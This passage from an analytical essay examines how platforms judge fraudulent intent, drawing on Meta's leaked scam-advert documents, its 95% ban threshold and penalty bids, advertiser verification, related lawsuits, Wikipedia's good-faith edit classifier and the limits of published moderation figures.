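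Asking users about their intent provides little evidence when scammers give the same answer as honest users. Suppose a platform asks everyone who writes to a stranger to choose a reason from a menu, and 90% of honest senders and 99% of scammers choose "to make friends". The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so this answer raises the probability of a scam from 0.1% to 0.11%. An admission such as "to sell an investment" would be much stronger evidence, but few scammers would make it. Al-Lawati and colleagues' questioning system, Bot-Mod, got useful evidence from the wording of longer answers, which a menu choice doesn't provide.

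A user's answer is more useful if it states a fact that someone can check later. A site can ask reviewers whether anyone paid them or gave them the product, instead of asking whether their praise is sincere. If an invoice later shows that a reviewer was paid and denied it, the false answer is itself a violation, and the site doesn't have to prove what the reviewer was thinking. This deters lying only if such evidence turns up often enough and the penalty is severe enough to be worth avoiding.

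Showing the answer to readers could also discourage some lies. Someone who shares a hateful post to condemn it loses nothing by labelling it "shared to criticise", but a recruiter who chose that label would undercut the message. Similarly, a private message could show the sender's statement that they will not ask for money, which would give the recipient a reason to stop if a request came. Wang and colleagues did not test their proposal, and people would probably abuse public labels too. For example, a group that treats its contempt as a joke might enjoy posting it under the label "shared to criticise".

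## Records of deployed systems

An advertiser gives a platform much more evidence of intent than a commenter, including payment details, a link to a website and, over time, a record of complaints. According to disinfocode.eu, where companies report on their work against disinformation in the EU, Meta reviews an advert's text, images, targeting and landing page before the advert runs. Fraud should therefore be easier to detect in adverts than in private messages. Internal documents suggest that Meta's systems flagged much of this fraud, but that many of the flagged advertisers kept advertising.

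### The Meta documents

On 6 November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a cache of these documents, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces his article. In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which are those with clear signs of fraud. Another document from late 2024 put the revenue from these adverts at about $7 billion a year. A better-known figure, $16 billion or about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, also includes revenue from adverts for banned goods and services such as illegal casinos.

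Advertisers on Meta's platforms compete in auctions. Before the bidding, automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising, but from 2024 they had to pay more to win an auction, which Meta called a "penalty bid".

As a simplified example, suppose Meta penalizes suspected scammers by counting their bids at 70% of their value, and an honest advertiser bids $8. A suspect who bids $10 will lose, because the bid counts as only $7. A suspect who can afford to bid $12 will still win, because that bid counts as $8.40. The penalty drives out scammers with thin profits but not those who make the most from each victim. It also raises costs for any honest advertiser the system suspects.

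Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. In tests of the penalty bids, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly, which counts against the suspicion that Meta introduced the bids to make money. Meta told the British consumer organisation Which? that the documents focused on its attempts to measure the problem and left out much of what it did in response (Cavaglieri, *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*).

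The objection about selection is reasonable, since outsiders can't tell what else is in Meta's files. It applies more to the estimates of scale than to the 95% threshold or the penalty bids. Stone defended the purpose of the penalty bids and did not deny that they existed.

### What a 95% threshold implies

A threshold reflects a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm that a ban would prevent if the advertiser is one, and C the harm the ban would do if the advertiser is honest. If the only choice is whether to ban, a ban does more good than harm when

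p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

If a wrongful ban is as bad as leaving a fraudster in place, the threshold should be 50%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold should be 80%. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad.

Wrongful bans arguably deserve heavy weight, because a small shop that gets most of its customers through Instagram could fail while it waits for an appeal, and automated errors can affect many people at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals on its platforms in late 2025. A sound estimate already accounts for how rare fraud is, so that rarity isn't a further reason to let an advertiser with a score of 90% continue.

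Banning advertisers only when they are at least 95% likely to be fraudsters makes sense if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudster stay. That ratio seems too high in most cases, because a fraudster who stays can rob many people. Suppose 1,000 advertisers score below 95%, with an average of 90%, and the scores are accurate. Banning them all would remove 900 fraudsters and 100 honest businesses. Few people would be comfortable with 100 wrongful bans, but letting all 1,000 continue would leave 900 fraudsters free to advertise.

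Victims bear most of the losses from fraud, while Meta loses revenue whenever it bans a paying advertiser, honest or not. This gives Meta a reason to set the threshold for a ban higher than a neutral party would. According to one document from November 2024, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. The same document states that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

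According to another document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is about 4% of the $3.5 billion. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support him. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is nearly 19 times the 0.15% figure. Honest advertisers would have bought some of the freed ad space, so the net loss would have been smaller, but a strict company-wide limit of 0.15% would still be hard to reconcile with that plan.

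All of this assumes that 95 out of 100 advertisers with a score of 95% are fraudsters. Meta hasn't published the data needed to check this. If the scores are too low, nearly all advertisers at 80% may be fraudsters, and the threshold is even stricter than it looks. If the scores are too high, a lower threshold would hurt more honest businesses than in the example.

A platform can also take steps short of a ban. It could ban an advertiser at 95% certainty, and at 60% hold the adverts until the advertiser proves who they are. A wrongful hold does less damage than a wrongful ban, so it needs less certainty. Penalty bids are another middle option, but they let the advert reach users if the suspected advertiser pays enough.

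### Failures before and after detection

The threshold was one of several reasons scam adverts stayed up. In 2022, Meta's staff noted a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, and the company classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem. This fits the explanation that developers never trained classifiers for the task.

Some scams didn't break Meta's written rules. In the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest, according to a Meta presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets, discounts of 80% on a designer brand and job adverts from people posing as large technology companies. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam adverts from a fake account in the name of Canada's prime minister, and one wrote "Current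 policies would not flag this account!" A Meta spokesman said the company had removed those adverts for other reasons. A better classifier that enforced the same rules wouldn't help with such cases.

In other cases, Meta knew of violations and allowed the advertiser to continue. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. An employee began sending out reports naming the week's "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. Reuters checked five accounts from one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later.

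In 2023, Meta staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

Such reports can matter a lot. In one case, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment. The account had a real person's name and history, so a check of its age or identity would have found nothing wrong. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account, but it stayed online for weeks. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four others lost money.

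The clearest evidence that Meta could have done more comes from its business with Chinese advertisers, which Horwitz and Engen Tham described in a second article in December 2025. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from adverts for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and again let new Chinese agencies onto its platforms, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

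These figures include gambling and pornography, which reviewers can often recognise without working out anyone's intent, so the team may have had less success with fraud alone. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Still, the problem halved when the company assigned people to it and largely returned after they left, so the difficulty of judging intent was not its main cause.

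We can learn little from this about the Lisbon message, because its sender buys no advert and has no landing page. Meta's staff estimated that users met 22 billion scam attempts a day outside paid adverts, including hoax dating profiles, but the 95% rule and the penalty bids applied to advertisers.

### Checking who the advertiser is

Checking an advertiser's identity doesn't require judging intent. According to a later Reuters article, republished by Interaksyon as *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), most advertisers on Meta needed only a user account, which anyone could open with an email address or phone number and an unverified name. The article also cites a 2022 analysis which found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products.

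That last figure changes how much evidence is needed to identify a fraudulent account. On the platform in the earlier example, where 1 account in 1,000 was fraudulent, 95% certainty required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. If even a tenth of new advertisers were fraudsters, a ratio of 171 would be enough. Stone said that Meta routinely disables bad new accounts, some on the day they are created.

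Meta's own tests found that mandatory verification immediately cut scam adverts by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger drops over about a year, of 96% for investment scam adverts and 94% for those impersonating someone. But Taiwan had also introduced its own AI system to scan adverts, a portal for public reports and the threat of large fines, so these drops can't all be attributed to verification. The ministry also counted particular kinds of scam, while Meta's figure covers scam adverts in general.

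Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries, and when Meta blocked their adverts in Taiwan, its systems showed them more often to users in other markets. Meta's staff concluded that verifying advertisers in one country would shift the harm to others unless the company enforced verification globally. The reduction in one country can therefore overstate the reduction worldwide.

Some verified advertisers are dishonest. In Taiwan, verified advertisers produced about half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones, so classifiers still have to detect harmful ads from verified accounts. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best with other measures.

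According to the documents, Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. On its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, a 4.8% loss would be almost $8 billion, though some of that would be money from fraud. Meta decided to require universal verification only where the law required it.

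Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) sets a goal of getting 90% of advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. When The Record asked why the goal wasn't 100%, Meta replied that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". It expects the remaining 10% to come from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, but that figure isn't comparable to Meta's target, because a small minority of advertisers could account for 90% of revenue.

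A platform can also check whether an advertiser is allowed to sell what it offers. Google requires financial advertisers in many countries to show that the national regulator has authorised them. According to Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*, this requirement has helped the company block or remove 327.8 million unauthorised adverts for financial services worldwide. Some of those adverts may not have been fraudulent, but Google could act without determining which were.

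### The lawsuits

Several public authorities have sued Meta, mostly relying on Reuters' reporting. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, California's Santa Clara County on 11 May 2026 and Rhode Island on 22 October 2026. The Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit group, filed a class action in Washington, DC, in April.

Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026) reports Santa Clara County's allegations that Meta tolerated fraud for profit and limited how much it would lose by fighting the fraud. The county also alleges that Meta let middlemen sell advertising accounts that were protected from enforcement. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers make adverts. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of the state's examples, an advert that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45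 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the adverts and a court-appointed monitor.

According to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026), Meta called the suit "unfounded" and accused the attorney general of ignoring its work against scams. In the Virgin Islands, Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case. *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement* (Simon, 2026) reported on 1 September that the judge was still considering whether the two sides should exchange evidence while that request is pending.

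Meta has a strong defence in Section 230, a US law that broadly protects web companies from suits over what other people post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (July 2026) reported that Meta has raised this defence against the Consumer Federation, which disputes that the law applies. The law professor Eric Goldman told American Banker that Section 230 could also protect Meta in the Santa Clara case.

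Private investors have mostly lost their suits over scam adverts. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, discusses two suits over Facebook adverts that lured people into buying nearly worthless Chinese shares. In March 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed one of them, *Suddeth*, because the plaintiffs blamed Meta for amplifying adverts that the scammers had written. The judge let the other, *Bouck*, proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated part of the adverts. In June, the judge dismissed *Bouck* as well, because a federal securities statute barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims. In July, a different judge relied on the same statute to reject two similar suits.

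In the March ruling, the judge also considered what a company knows when software reviews its adverts. Of one advert, the judge wrote, "Even a cursory look would warrant suspicion that the ad is fraudulent." Meta answered that nobody had looked, because its review was automated. The judge rejected this excuse because Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman thinks the judge passed too quickly over the difficult question of when a machine can be said to know something. A recorded probability of fraud might make that question easier, because a company that charges an advertiser more on suspicion of fraud can hardly deny suspecting it.

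Judges have also disagreed about whether Meta's terms of service promise users protection. One called the relevant terms "unambiguous and well-defined promises", according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*, but the judge in *Bouck* found no binding obligation in them. In September 2026, Meta told a federal appeals court that its terms don't commit it to the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

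The complaints add little independent evidence so far because they draw heavily on the documents Reuters described. That could change if a court orders Meta to hand over more of its records. Dismissals under Section 230 or securities law don't settle whether Meta's systems recognised the fraud.

### Wikipedia's good-faith model

Wikipedia offers a rare example of a deployed classifier whose stated purpose is to estimate intent. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, trained one model to predict whether an edit damages an article and another to predict whether the editor acted in good faith. Volunteer editors supplied the labels by answering both questions about samples of past edits.

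Keeping the questions separate matters because newcomers often do damage by accident, and a single score for bad edits would not distinguish this from deliberate damage. An editor who breaks a table while correcting a date needs help, while one who replaces the date with an insult needs a warning or a block.

Because the labels are readers' judgements, the good-faith score should work well for obvious vandalism, but an employee who politely rewrites an article to favour their company may get a high score. The models have also used account details, such as whether the editor is logged in and how long ago they registered, which count against honest newcomers.

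Wikipedia uses the score mainly to help volunteers choose which recent edits to check. Volunteers can choose how broad a filter to use. A broader one catches more bad-faith edits but also flags more honest ones, which take time to check. Most edits are made in good faith, so even a useful filter will flag many honest editors. A volunteer who checks such an edit can leave it in place, so wrongly flagging it does far less harm than wrongly banning an advertiser.

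### What exposed the scams

Companies' reports on misuse describe how some frauds were discovered, often with the help of outside information. In one operation in early 2026, Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres after police forces shared information with it. Work with the Nigerian police and Britain's National Crime Agency led to seven arrests at another centre. Through a programme for sharing intelligence about fraud, Meta also removed more than 15,000 accounts, pages and other items that used the personas of Japanese women looking for relationships. Such a profile may look ordinary by itself but becomes much more suspicious once someone connects it with thousands of similar ones.

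AI companies and messaging platforms usually see different parts of a fraud. In August 2025, Meta's WhatsApp announced that it had worked with OpenAI to disrupt a scam centre in Cambodia. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write an opening text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat, and then moved their targets to Telegram. OpenAI could see the drafting and WhatsApp could see the accounts, but neither could follow the whole scam from its own records.

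Some of Meta's newer tools use account patterns and conversations without banning anyone. Facebook is testing a warning on friend requests from accounts with, for example, few mutual friends or a location in another country. Someone who has just moved might well trigger the warning, but it does them little harm. On Messenger, if a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, Meta asks the user whether to send recent messages to an AI system for review. This lets the classifier read a conversation with one participant's consent.

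Published cases aren't a representative sample of fraud, because companies choose which successes to describe. Large operations that involve the police make better announcements than a single account that a classifier caught on the account's first day. The reports show that tips and links between accounts can expose scams, but not what share of scams each method finds.

### What the public figures leave out

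The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. Each entry gives the ground for the decision, such as scams or fraud, and states whether software detected the content and whether it made the decision. In one entry, TikTok removed a video as misinformation, with both steps automated. Researchers can use the database to count how often platforms act on scams automatically. But platforms make entries only when they act, so the database omits the scams they miss, and an entry doesn't establish that the decision was right.

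Company totals have the same gap. Meta removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% covers only adverts that Meta removed, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of all scam adverts that Meta caught. If Meta had missed another 159 million, its recall would have been only 50%, and it could still have reported 92%. The 159 million also can't be compared with the estimate of 15 billion a day, which counts the times users saw scam adverts rather than the adverts themselves.

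Complaints are an imperfect measure of how many scams users see. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports that complaints about scam adverts fell by more than half in 15 months, which may mean that users saw fewer scams. But people may also stop complaining if nothing happens when they do, and they don't report the most effective scams because they don't recognise them.

In its reports for the first half of 2026, Meta also estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If people produced 300 billion items and Meta removed a billion of them, a rate just under 0.1% could mean that nearly 300 million removals, or 30%, were wrong. The true share may be far lower, but this figure can't show it, and it doesn't separate scams from other violations.

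Outsiders have difficulty checking a company that knows how they will do it. Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its adverts, to see how common scams were. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used in these searches, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

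Stone replied that Meta removed these adverts from its platforms as well as from the library, so users benefited. But the search results no longer fairly represented the adverts that nobody had searched for. A Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Meta added the method to a "playbook" for other countries.
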